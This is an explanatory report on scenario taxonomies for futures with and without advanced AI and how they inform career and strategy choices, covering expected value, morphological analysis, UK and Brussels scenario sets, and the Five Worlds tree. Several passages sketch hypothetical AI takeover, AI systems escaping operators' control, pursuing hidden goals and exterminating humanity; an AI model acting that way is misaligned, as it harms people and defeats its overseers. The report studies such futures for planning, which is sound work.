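# Scenario taxonomies for futures with and without advanced AI, and their use in deciding where individual action matters

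## What scenario taxonomies are for

A scenario taxonomy is a set of classes meant to cover the futures that matter for a decision. In writing about AI, typical classes are a future in which progress stalls, one in which governments deliberately delay it, and one in which somebody builds machines far more capable than any human, with good or bad results. Researchers, funders and people choosing a career use these classes to work out where their effort would make a difference, since a job that is very useful in one future can be nearly useless in another.

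Suppose a biologist wants to spend the next five years reducing the chance of a global catastrophe, and has three offers. She could join the safety team of an AI company. She could help set up a public institution that inspects AI systems, which will need perhaps three years to get a legal mandate, a budget and staff. Or she could work on pandemic preparedness, which includes early detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccines. Assume she would be about equally good at all three.

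If AI able to transform society arrives within two years, the institution will still be hiring when the important decisions fall, and the company is probably the place to be. If it takes fifteen years, the order reverses: the institution will have had a decade of practice by then, while most of what she did for the company's 2027 models will be obsolete. And if AI progress stalls for a generation, both AI jobs address a problem that hasn't come, and pandemics, which do not wait for AI, look like the best use of her time. (This is simplified. A pandemic could hit in any of these futures, and AI could make one more likely by helping people to design pathogens.)

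### Scenarios, forecasts and parameters

A scenario describes one possible future, which a planner uses to test decisions without claiming that it will happen. It can be a year-by-year narrative or a single sentence. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, asks in its April 2024 research agenda that an AI scenario cover both the technical and the social side of AI development. A forecast gives a probability or a date for a defined event, such as a 30% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2028. Events can show that a forecast was badly calibrated, but a scenario that never comes true may still have been useful if it exposed a weakness in someone's plan.

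The difference between a scenario and a forecast is easiest to see where one group has produced both. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a narrative in which AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and, in one ending, wipe out humanity. The group's forecasts then changed considerably. In December 2025 it put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, remarked that even at publication the group's own dates had been later than 2027. In August 2026 he gave even odds to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines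 Update* that they all now expected that milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The story in *AI 2027* stayed the same throughout. Anyone who had used it to test a plan had no reason to discard the test when the dates moved, though they had good reason to change how much weight they gave the result.

Scenarios differ in the values of one or more strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that change which actions are useful. For the biologist, the obvious parameter is when advanced AI arrives. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, who takes the term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, adds the speed at which AI keeps improving once it is powerful and the difficulty of technical alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Planners have several methods for combining such parameters into scenarios, from small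 grids to computer-assisted clustering. Katzke also notes that some actors can change a parameter that others must take as given, as when a foreign minister can influence whether countries agree on AI safety standards and the biologist can't.

Authors use several terms for these futures loosely, so this report defines them here. *Advanced AI* means AI able to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which many sources call "transformative AI". *Superintelligence* means AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. An *AI takeover* has happened when AI systems control the world's resources and humans cannot regain that control, whether or not humanity survives. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, falls somewhere among these, and people define it quite differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting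 Research Institute, 2026) has one of the more exact definitions. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Someone using a looser definition will give an earlier date for AGI even if they expect the same progress in AI. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the dates at which some stated level of AI arrives.

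### Expected value

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to compare expected values. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. To keep the sums short, divide the biologist's futures into only two, and give each job an invented score for the good that it would do:

| | Advanced AI by the end of 2028 | Later or never |
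|---|---|---|
| AI company | 9 | 3 |
| Public institution | 1 | 7 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 4 | 4 |

If she puts the chance of the early future at 20%, the company job is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, the institution is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 5.8, and pandemic work is worth 4, so she should build the institution. At 50%, the company job is worth 6 and the other two are worth 4 each, so she should join the company. If *p* is the probability of the early future, the company job is worth 3 + 6*p* and the institution is worth 7 − 6*p*. These are equal when *p* is one third, so she only needs to know whether the chance of advanced AI coming by the end of 2028 is above or below one third.

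Pandemic work never has the highest expected value in this table, whatever the probability, partly because of how the classes are drawn. The right-hand column combines the fifteen-year future with the stalled one, in which pandemic work is the best option. Someone who thought a stall likely would therefore want to separate them. The choice of classes can change which action looks best even before anyone assigns a probability. Still, pandemic work never scores below 4, while the company can fall to 3 and the institution to 1. An action that does acceptably well across many scenarios, even if it is best in none, is a *robust action*, and people who distrust their own probabilities have reason to favour it.

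These scores are hard to assign well because the biologist would need an account of how catastrophe happens in each future, which Katzke calls a threat model, and an account of how people avoid it, which he calls a *theory of victory*. He wants theories of victory to be plausible, to guide action, and to last. The last condition is demanding because a policy that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year still leaves about a 63% chance of one within a century, so the yearly risk has to keep falling. He also warns against scoring actions only by how much they reduce the risk from AI. AI might help humanity deal with other dangers, so the strategy that most reduces AI risk may not be the one that most reduces total risk, which matters to someone choosing between AI work and pandemic work.

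### Where scenario planning came from

Testing plans against several futures is older than concern about AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, was studying war between two nuclear powers. No such war had been fought, so he had no past cases to analyze. He instead wrote out sequences of events by which one might begin, escalate and end, and called them "scenarios", a word from film and theatre. He wanted officials to think through situations they would otherwise have refused to consider.

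The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two 1985 articles in *Harvard Business Review*. Oil companies had long planned on single forecasts of steadily growing demand and cheap supply, and those forecasts had mostly come true. Wack thought this was dangerous because managers learned to rely on them. A forecast that extends the recent past is right in most years, because most years resemble the one before, but it fails when the structure of the business changes, which is when a wrong plan costs the most. Before the oil shock of 1973, Shell's planners had worked through futures in which the producing countries restricted supply and raised prices. Wack wanted managers to notice the assumptions on which their existing plans depended, without asking them to believe in any one of these futures.

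### The case for scenarios in AI strategy

Katzke made a similar argument about AI in February 2024, starting with expert opinion. The best-known evidence came from a large survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katzke cautioned against any simple use of the results, quoting the survey paper's observation that respondents gave such different answers to many questions that only a few of them could be close to the truth. The average answer was also unreliable because it changed with the wording of the questions.

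That wording effect is large in the AI Impacts survey, which asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be close. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds to the first by 2047 and to the second by 2116. The next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, produced dates of 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. The gap has shrunk from 69 years to 56, and AI Impacts says it does not know why it is so large. Depending on which date they use, a biologist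 could be planning for about sixteen years or for longer than a working life.

Professional forecasters might have done better, but Katzke thought they lacked their main tool, a reference class of similar past events from which to take a base rate. There are hundreds of past cases for predicting whether a sitting government will win re-election, but none for predicting whether humanity will come safely through the arrival of advanced AI. The track record Katzke cited was mixed. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that its forecasts narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, was more favorable but still described such questions as tending to be harder than most. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought domain experts together with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction,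 the two groups argued for months without converging on the risk of extinction from AI.

This is decent evidence that AI forecasts deserve little trust, but weaker evidence that scenarios help. Katzke did not present scenarios as a substitute for forecasts. He acknowledged that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which are more likely. That still requires forecasting, but less of it. The biologist at first needed a date, but after using scenarios she only needed to know whether a single probability was above or below one third, which even a poor forecaster can sometimes tell her. This fits Katzke's recommendation to use scenarios both to compare strategies and to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

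Part of his case is now out of date. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind. But AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Every score in the biologist's table is a conditional judgment (*if* advanced AI comes by 2028, how much will one more person at the company have mattered?), so the recent gains are more relevant to the probabilities than to the scores.

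In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI even by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), which is below the threshold of one third, so she should build the institution. Lifland and colleagues' range is above the threshold, so on their figures she should join the company.

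There are reasons for caution about both sets. The panel answered months before METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, concluded in a report that progress at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. That report influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters in general had also underestimated the pace of progress over the preceding 18 months, superforecasters most of all. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check how reliable its conclusion is.

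In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below even. Given that uncertainty, he considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it bets on 2027 with no fallback in case the crucial events come later. By that rule the institution is a poor choice unless the biologist can find something useful to do there before it opens.

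### Dividing, ranking and weighting

All this fits in a small table when there are only two futures and three jobs. Real taxonomies have to cover many more futures, and people who use them perform three operations that are easy to confuse.

*Dividing* means choosing the questions that split possible futures into classes. A split is useful when some action is worth more on one side of it than on the other. The biologist's two columns were inadequate because they put a long delay and a permanent stall in the same class. *Ranking* means ordering the classes from good to bad. This forces people to say what they value, but it does not tell them where to work, since the worst future may be one that nobody can do anything about. To decide where to work, they need *weighting*, which combines the probability of each class with the actor's influence in it, meaning how much one unit of that actor's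 effort would change the expected outcome there. A future in which success is nearly certain or nearly impossible has little bearing on the biologist's decision, almost regardless of how likely that future is. She should be guided by the contested futures, which may differ from those that are contested for a foreign minister.

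## Building scenarios by combining uncertain factors

Most people who divide the future into classes start from a list of strategic parameters, give each one a few possible values, such as "early" and "late", and treat every combination of values as a scenario. As parameters are added, there are soon too many combinations for anyone to think through, and the methods in use differ mainly in how they deal with this.

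### Grids

The economist Anton Korinek built scenarios from a single parameter, the arrival of AGI, with three values: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Convergence Analysis treats this as the simplest case in its review of scenario methods. Because only one factor varies, the list is short enough for a planner to check a plan against it in an afternoon. Korinek's scenarios are close to the three futures used earlier to compare the biologist's job offers.

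But the five-year case, which favors the AI company, includes both a world where ordinary training methods are enough to keep AI systems under control and one where nothing anyone has tried works, and the value of the company job differs between them.

A second parameter separates these worlds. In the usual two-by-two grid, the planner combines two extremes of each of two parameters to get four cells. Suppose the biologist crosses early and late arrival with easy and hard alignment. The company job is probably most valuable when arrival is early and alignment is hard. If arrival is early and alignment is easy, the company's engineers might have managed without her, and she might do more good on pandemics, since an AI system that reliably obeys its users will also obey users who want to design a pathogen. The grid leaves out the middle of each range, such as arrival in seven years, when the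 institution will exist but have little experience. Everything else, such as who leads AI development, either stays fixed or gets written into the stories without anyone deciding to include it.

Convergence Analysis includes intermediate cases by using a three-by-three grid, which crosses Korinek's three cases with the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic views of technical safety that Anthropic distinguishes. The grid also shows how the two parameters interact. Taking one parameter at a time, a planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard. But if alignment is easy, she might prefer the earlier date, because AI might then do more good than harm.

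The nine cells contain only about seven different futures, though, because there is no AGI under "business as usual" and the difficulty of aligning it hardly matters. Someone who fills in the whole grid will write nearly the same scenario three times. The wasted effort is small here but becomes large in a grid with thousands of cells.

### How combinations multiply

The number of scenarios is the product of the number of values each parameter can take. Five yes-or-no parameters give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, nine give 512, and each additional parameter with three values triples the total. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through the combinations directly for up to around four to six parameters.

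Hua and Belfield reached that limit in a paper on whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They used five parameters:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Which input matters most for progress (algorithms, computing power or data) | 3 |
| Speed of development | 3 |
| Capability of the systems | 3 |
| Number of developers at a comparable level | 3 |
| Whether developers are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate | 6 |

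These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 scenarios. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each parameter separately, which takes 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 judgments. (The last parameter is really two, so they kept one interaction.)

The shortcut is safe only if each parameter has the same effect whatever values the others take, which seems unlikely here. Consider a hypothetical antitrust case that takes four years. If AI develops slowly, four years is tolerable. If many developers are at a similar level, there may be no dominant company to sue. But if AI develops fast and one company is ahead, the court may not rule until that company's position is permanent. Someone who judged fast development and a single leading developer separately could easily miss how bad the combination is.

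Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) instead kept 14 parameters in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, including the pace of the transition, the type of developer and the strength of international governance. Four of these have four values and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper gives the total number of values as 47, but the factors in its multiplication add up to 46.) At one minute per scenario, going through all of them would take almost 29 years working nonstop, compared with one working day for Hua and Belfield's set.

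### General morphological analysis

Planners who want many parameters and their interactions usually turn to general morphological analysis. The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it for problems that have many dimensions and resist measurement. It has four steps:

1. List the parameters and the possible values of each.
2. Compare the values two at a time, and rule out pairs that cannot occur together.
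3. Keep every combination that contains no excluded pair.
4. Choose a few of the survivors that differ in ways that matter.

The second step makes large problems manageable because excluding one pair removes every combination that contains it, and the number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of combinations. The 46 values above form 981 pairs of values from different parameters, which a patient team could judge in a week or two.

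A small example combines three factors: the arrival of advanced AI (never, slow or fast), the leading actor (companies, states or none), and alignment (easy or hard). This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, some of which are inconsistent. If advanced AI never arrives, no one leads its development, and if it does arrive, someone must. This rules out four pairs: never with companies, never with states, slow with none, and fast with none. Each pair occurs in two combinations, one with easy alignment and one with hard, so excluding them removes eight combinations and leaves ten.

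Two of the ten differ only in how hard it would have been to align an advanced AI that never arrives. The biologist can merge them, which leaves nine:

| Arrival | Companies lead | States lead | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | ruled out | ruled out | one scenario |
| Slow | easy; hard | easy; hard | ruled out |
| Fast | easy; hard | easy; hard | ruled out |

The reduction from ten scenarios to nine is different in kind from the reduction from 18 to ten. A world in which alignment is hard and advanced AI never comes is logically consistent, but the biologist merges it with its neighbor because the difference doesn't affect her choice. Someone who suspected that "never" might mean "not for fifty years" could reasonably keep the two separate.

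The exclusions also depend on definitions. If "none" meant that no developer was clearly ahead, slow arrival with no leader would be quite plausible. The list of actors also omits partnerships, though a government and several companies might build advanced AI together. Adding such a partnership as a fourth value gives 24 combinations at the start and 13 scenarios at the end.

Even nine scenarios may be too many to describe in detail. The biologist might keep four: no advanced AI; fast arrival led by companies with hard alignment; slow arrival led by states with hard alignment; and slow arrival led by companies with easy alignment. These differ enough to change how her three jobs rank. But she picked them without a rule, and she has dropped every future in which advanced AI arrives fast and states lead. If she forgets that this was a choice, she may start treating those futures as impossible.

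### Four scenarios from a survey

Kilian and colleagues had far too many combinations to choose from by hand, so they used expert ratings and a clustering algorithm. They sought respondents at universities, AI companies and organizations that study existential risk, and through alignment forums and a conference at Stanford. Respondents rated each value separately, first for likelihood and then for impact on society and security. The team received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. The researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

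The team then paired the values and gave each pair the average of its two ratings. Human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a "competitive takeoff", in which governments and companies actively race for rapid gains, had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, the team had 1,120 left. (That is more than the 981 that the 14 parameters allow. The appendix also defines three superintelligence scenarios outside those parameters, and counting them would bring the total to 1,119, so they probably explain the difference.) Finally, the team ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group. It used the groups to write four scenarios:

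- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI stays weak for decades, and advanced AI comes only after about 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: a few giant companies develop advanced AI between about 2042 and 2062, faster than institutions can adapt.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: over the same period, general capabilities emerge from many simple AI systems that interact across networks.
- *Emergence*: before 2042, an arms race ends in a sudden jump in capability in East or South Asia. The team scores this as somewhat unlikely, with very high impact.

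This is an ingenious way to reduce millions of combinations to four groups. But k-means requires the user to choose the number of groups, so the data did not determine that there should be four.

A bigger problem is that an average doesn't show whether two things go together. The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of the less likely one, so if the ratings were probabilities, the pair above could score at most 0.51. They aren't probabilities, since respondents gave 42% to advanced AI in under 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to more than 40 years, which adds up to 151%. In the original method, someone compares each pair and asks, for example, whether a fast takeoff is compatible with an arms race. Experts weren't asked that in the survey, and the answer can't be worked out from the averages.

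The team also calculated which ratings rose and fell together. For instance, ratings for fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with ratings for arrival more than 40 years away. These are correlations between opinions, so they are evidence of how the factors are related in reality only if the people who gave the ratings understand those relationships.

Convergence Analysis makes the same point about the whole exercise. The scenarios describe clusters of expert forecasts, so they have predictive value only to the extent that the forecasts do. This is awkward, because the case for using scenarios started from the unreliability of expert forecasts about AI. Respondents in 2022 rated arrival within 20 years about as low as arrival after more than 40. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about 2027, the experts gave the lowest of their three ratings to what actually happened.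 (The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with its median of 2050, would side with the 2022 respondents.)

The clustering carries such errors into the scenarios, where they are hard to see. *Emergence* is the only one of the four scenarios with advanced AI before 2042, and the only one in which advanced AI first appears outside the West. A planner who expects American companies to develop it within a few years, which is not an unusual view in 2026, therefore has no scenario to use.

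### Causal diagrams

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, takes another approach to handling many parameters. According to Convergence Analysis, they identified 26 parameters that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another, and modeled each with parameters of its own. They drew the result as a diagram, with links showing the influences between parameters.

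Morphological analysis records only that an arms race and careless safety testing are compatible, so it keeps combinations that contain both. A causal diagram has an arrow from the arms race to careless testing, and another from careless testing to the chance of catastrophe. The direction matters for choosing an intervention, because if the race causes the carelessness, a treaty that ends the race should also improve testing, while better testing would do little to end the race. A planner can enter her strategy as a change to one parameter in the diagram and trace its effect on the risk, whereas with a set of scenarios she has to work out the effect separately for each one.

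The drawback is that the diagram has to be right. A missing or reversed arrow distorts everything downstream of it, and nobody has seen the transition to advanced AI that the diagram is meant to describe. Convergence Analysis doubts that such a diagram can capture so complex a process, and adds that safety engineers have been moving away from simple cause-and-effect models for similar reasons. A list of scenarios is cruder, but a mistake in one scenario doesn't affect the others.

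### The UK government's scenarios

Two recent scenario sets were built with morphological analysis and published for officials to read. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) revises a set that the office built in 2023 and published in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed to the original. The office chose five "critical uncertainties" (its term for strategic parameters) and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible and incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which excluded eight that had passed the consistency test.

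The office revised the set because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023. It reviewed the five uncertainties, decided they still covered the main questions, and made modest adjustments after peer review. It moved constraints on progress, such as shortages of computing power, into the uncertainty about capability, where they have the most direct effect. It also separated labor displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what AI does to their jobs. It rewrote all the evidence and scenarios, and added a scenario with entirely new themes, *Augmented Growth*, to balance risks with opportunities.

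The six uncertainties now have scales from 1 to 5, and each scenario has a score on every scale:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
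| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score does not always mean a good outcome. A 5 for labor displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are about as capable as closed ones.

The first four scenarios can be compared in two pairs, each with equal AI capability scores. *Open Frontier* differs from *Slow Burn* in that powerful open-weight models are everywhere, attackers generally outpace defenders, and systems that have escaped their operators' control cause service outages. In *Augmented Growth*, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, whereas in *Transformation Economy*, two American companies dominate, unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit leaves the UK. Adoption is high in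 both of these scenarios, so most of the contrast between them would be hard to express without the new scale for jobs.

However, only one scenario has the highest capability, and it also has the lowest scores for security and global cooperation. The office's reasons include that safety measures tend to lag behind capability and that more capable AI feeds arms races. These reasons suggest that the combination is likely, but they don't rule out the alternatives. Because the set omits those alternatives, an official who tests a plan against it can't tell which failures in *Take-Off* come from the speed of progress and which come from the AI systems' hidden goals. The set also has no scenario with high capability and low adoption, though the office acknowledges that this could happen, for example if legal or organizational barriers hold.

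Even the lowest score on the capability scale, 1, means AI substantially more capable than today's, so the set includes no scenario in which AI progress stops.

How much a gap matters depends on the decision. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. It was asking how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, so it had little use for a parameter about whether such AI would exist.

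### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, cut 25 candidate parameters to nine. It wanted parameters that were as causally independent as possible, so it excluded those that mainly act through others or mainly result from them. For example, it excluded a global economic crisis because its main effect would be to reduce funding for AI development, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

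The Centre discarded one factor as derivative, and about a year later the UK office gave almost the same factor its own scale. Both choices make sense. Independent parameters are better for generating scenarios because each adds real variety. But officials have to deal with unemployment whether or not it is an independent cause, so a description of 2030 that left it out would be of little use to them.

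Each of the Centre's nine parameters is a yes-or-no question, usually with a threshold. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that AI systems can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another parameter is a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. Nine such questions give 512 combinations, and one excluded pair of answers removes 128 of them, so the reasons for each exclusion carry a lot of weight. The Centre for Future Generations published several of its reasons, and they are of quite different kinds:

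- *Irrelevance.* Without automated AI research, the Centre expects AI to stay too weak for misalignment to be the main worry, so it treats the question of whether alignment methods scale as much less important. This is the same move as the merger in the worked example.
- *Contradiction.* If the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, no developer can be a year ahead of everyone, at least without an international agreement to pool development. The conflict involves three answers at once, so a check of pairs alone would miss it. (It also assumes that an American developer is in front. If a Chinese developer led by a year, both definitions would be satisfied.)
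- *Implausibility.* The Centre excluded a full US–China arms race without automated AI research, because it thought that governments would not give AI such priority otherwise.
- *Convenience.* It left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. It says openly that this is not because such a future is unlikely, but because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable.

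The third exclusion looks doubtful now. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was saying that countries across the world increasingly treat AI as a national security imperative, and there was no clear evidence by then of a threefold speed-up in research. The fourth exclusion is a reasonable editorial decision, but a reader who sees only the finished scenarios could mistake it for a finding that open models lead to disaster.

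The Centre sorted what remained into about ten storylines and sent drafts to 20 experts from outside the AI industry. It had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff between rival blocs was just as plausible, so the published version has both endings. The Centre considered giving probabilities and decided against it, as the UK office did.

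*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios, each with two endings. It maps them by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the best systems is. Unlike the axes of the two-by-two grid, these were added last, as a guide for readers, and the scenarios' positions are only approximate.

The UK office describes conditions in 2030 and adds a brief outlook to 2040, whereas Özcan and colleagues tell year-by-year stories that split at a particular event. In *The Plateau*, developers run short of high-quality data and investors lose interest. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any earlier public model. In one ending, *A Bright Winter*, the new model is only slightly better, AI stocks crash, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and widely available tool. In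 the other, *Decentralised Mayhem*, the run succeeds. A rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, outsiders remove its safeguards in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms smaller companies and local governments.

A planner can learn what to watch for from a split like this, but not from a set of scores for 2030. The split also means that the class name doesn't fit the whole scenario. *The Plateau* starts from the assumption that AI hits a hard ceiling, but that assumption fails in the second ending, so anyone who takes "plateau" to mean "little risk from AI" would be wrong about that ending.

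Scenarios that give specific dates also go out of date quickly. In *The Plateau*, progress has leveled off by late 2026 and companies cannot fund larger models. But the UK Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. It also cites METR's finding that by February 2026 the best models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 12 hours. A plateau could still come, but not on that schedule. The office chose to describe outcomes in 2030 and leave out the progress of particular models partly to avoid this problem.

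The OECD's four trajectories to 2030 vary only one factor, AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They include the stall that the UK scenarios lack, but users have to work out for themselves who controls the technology in each case and whether governments cooperate.

The two larger sets also differ on when international cooperation is possible. In the UK set, strong shared safety standards appear only in *Augmented Growth*, where capability is moderate. In *Diplomacy*, one of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, capability rises fast and safety tools fall behind, but two alarming incidents push governments into joint research and plans for a global monitoring agency. In one ending, a licensing system makes AI safe and widely beneficial, though a few firms control the market. The biologist's public institution would be valuable in both scenarios. But if she had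 read only the UK set, she might have concluded that it wouldn't be possible if AI progressed rapidly.

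## Sorting futures by questions, including futures without advanced AI

A planner can also build a taxonomy by asking questions about the future one at a time, choosing each question based on the last answer. This produces a tree whose end points are the classes. The tree can be much smaller than a grid because the planner asks a question only where the answer matters. When the biologist crossed three factors, she had to notice afterward that the difficulty of alignment made no difference if advanced AI never arrived, and then merge two scenarios by hand. If she had first asked whether advanced AI would arrive, she would have asked about alignment only on the branch where it did.

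For the planner to sensibly assign probabilities to a tree, it must be *exhaustive*, so that every possible future falls somewhere, and *exclusive*, so that no future falls in two places. Otherwise, her probabilities can add up to 100% while a real possibility gets none, or she may count one future twice. A yes-or-no question meets both requirements if it has exactly one correct answer in every future. "Will AI change everything?" doesn't, because two people who agree about every event of the next 30 years could still answer it differently.

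### Five Worlds of AI

Two theoretical computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, drew a small tree of this kind in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). They first ask whether AI fizzles out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilization will recognizably continue, and then whether the result is good or bad:

- AI fizzles out: *AI-Fizzle*
- AI doesn't fizzle out, and civilization recognizably continues
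  - good result: *Futurama*
  - bad result: *AI-Dystopia*
- AI doesn't fizzle out, and civilization does not recognizably continue
  - good result: *Singularia*
  - bad result: *Paperclipalypse*

In *AI-Fizzle*, AI progress stalls fairly soon. AI takes over some jobs and raises productivity, but people come to see it as they see nuclear power, whose early promise is still mostly unfulfilled.

In *Futurama*, AI transforms society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but it remains a tool, and hardly anyone thinks it is sentient. It reduces poverty and widens access to health care and education, and most of its harms come from human negligence or malice. In *AI-Dystopia*, the technology is similar, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, many people lose their jobs while a tiny elite gets rich, and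 rulers no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse an order.

In the other two worlds, AI systems no longer need human data, hardware or energy to improve, and they pursue goals of their own. Aaronson and Barak compare them to an alien civilization. In *Singularia*, they treat humans as benevolent gods would and provide unlimited abundance. In *Paperclipalypse*, they are hostile or indifferent to humans, who die out. The name refers to an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of this outcome, commented on the post that an AI with thousands of desires would be just as deadly if satisfying some of them used up all available resources and none required humans to flourish.

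The questions in this tree differ in kind. Whether AI fizzles is a question of fact, but Aaronson and Barak measure it against current expectations. These change, so a system that would have astonished people in 2023 might disappoint them in 2026.

Whether civilization recognizably continues is also mostly factual, but someone has to decide which features of civilization count. The question also combines several changes that could happen separately, since people might change beyond recognition while AI remained a tool. The physicist John Preskill asked where the world in which we all become cyborgs belonged. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged in *Singularia*, *AI-Dystopia* or *Futurama*, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. The reader's values therefore determine which of the three classes this future falls into, and with it whether civilization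 counts as recognizably continuing.

The choice between *Futurama* and *AI-Dystopia* is a value judgment. Aaronson and Barak concede that different people might give the same future either name, much as some people today emphasize the billions who have escaped poverty and others the inequality that remains. A planner could replace this question with a factual one, such as whether citizens can still remove their government. The classification would no longer indicate whether a future is good or bad, but people with different values could agree on where it belongs.

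The last fork, between *Singularia* and *Paperclipalypse*, looks factual because humans either survive or they don't. But survival and a good result are separate matters, and the two worlds cover only two of the four combinations:

| | Humans survive | Humans die out |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | *Singularia* | AI successors live rich and happy lives |
| Bad result | AI keeps humans alive in misery | *Paperclipalypse* |

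Readers of the post proposed both of the missing cases. Aaronson and Barak had said they were describing extreme cases and weren't trying to be exhaustive, so the omissions are hardly a mistake, but they matter to anyone who uses these worlds as a complete set.

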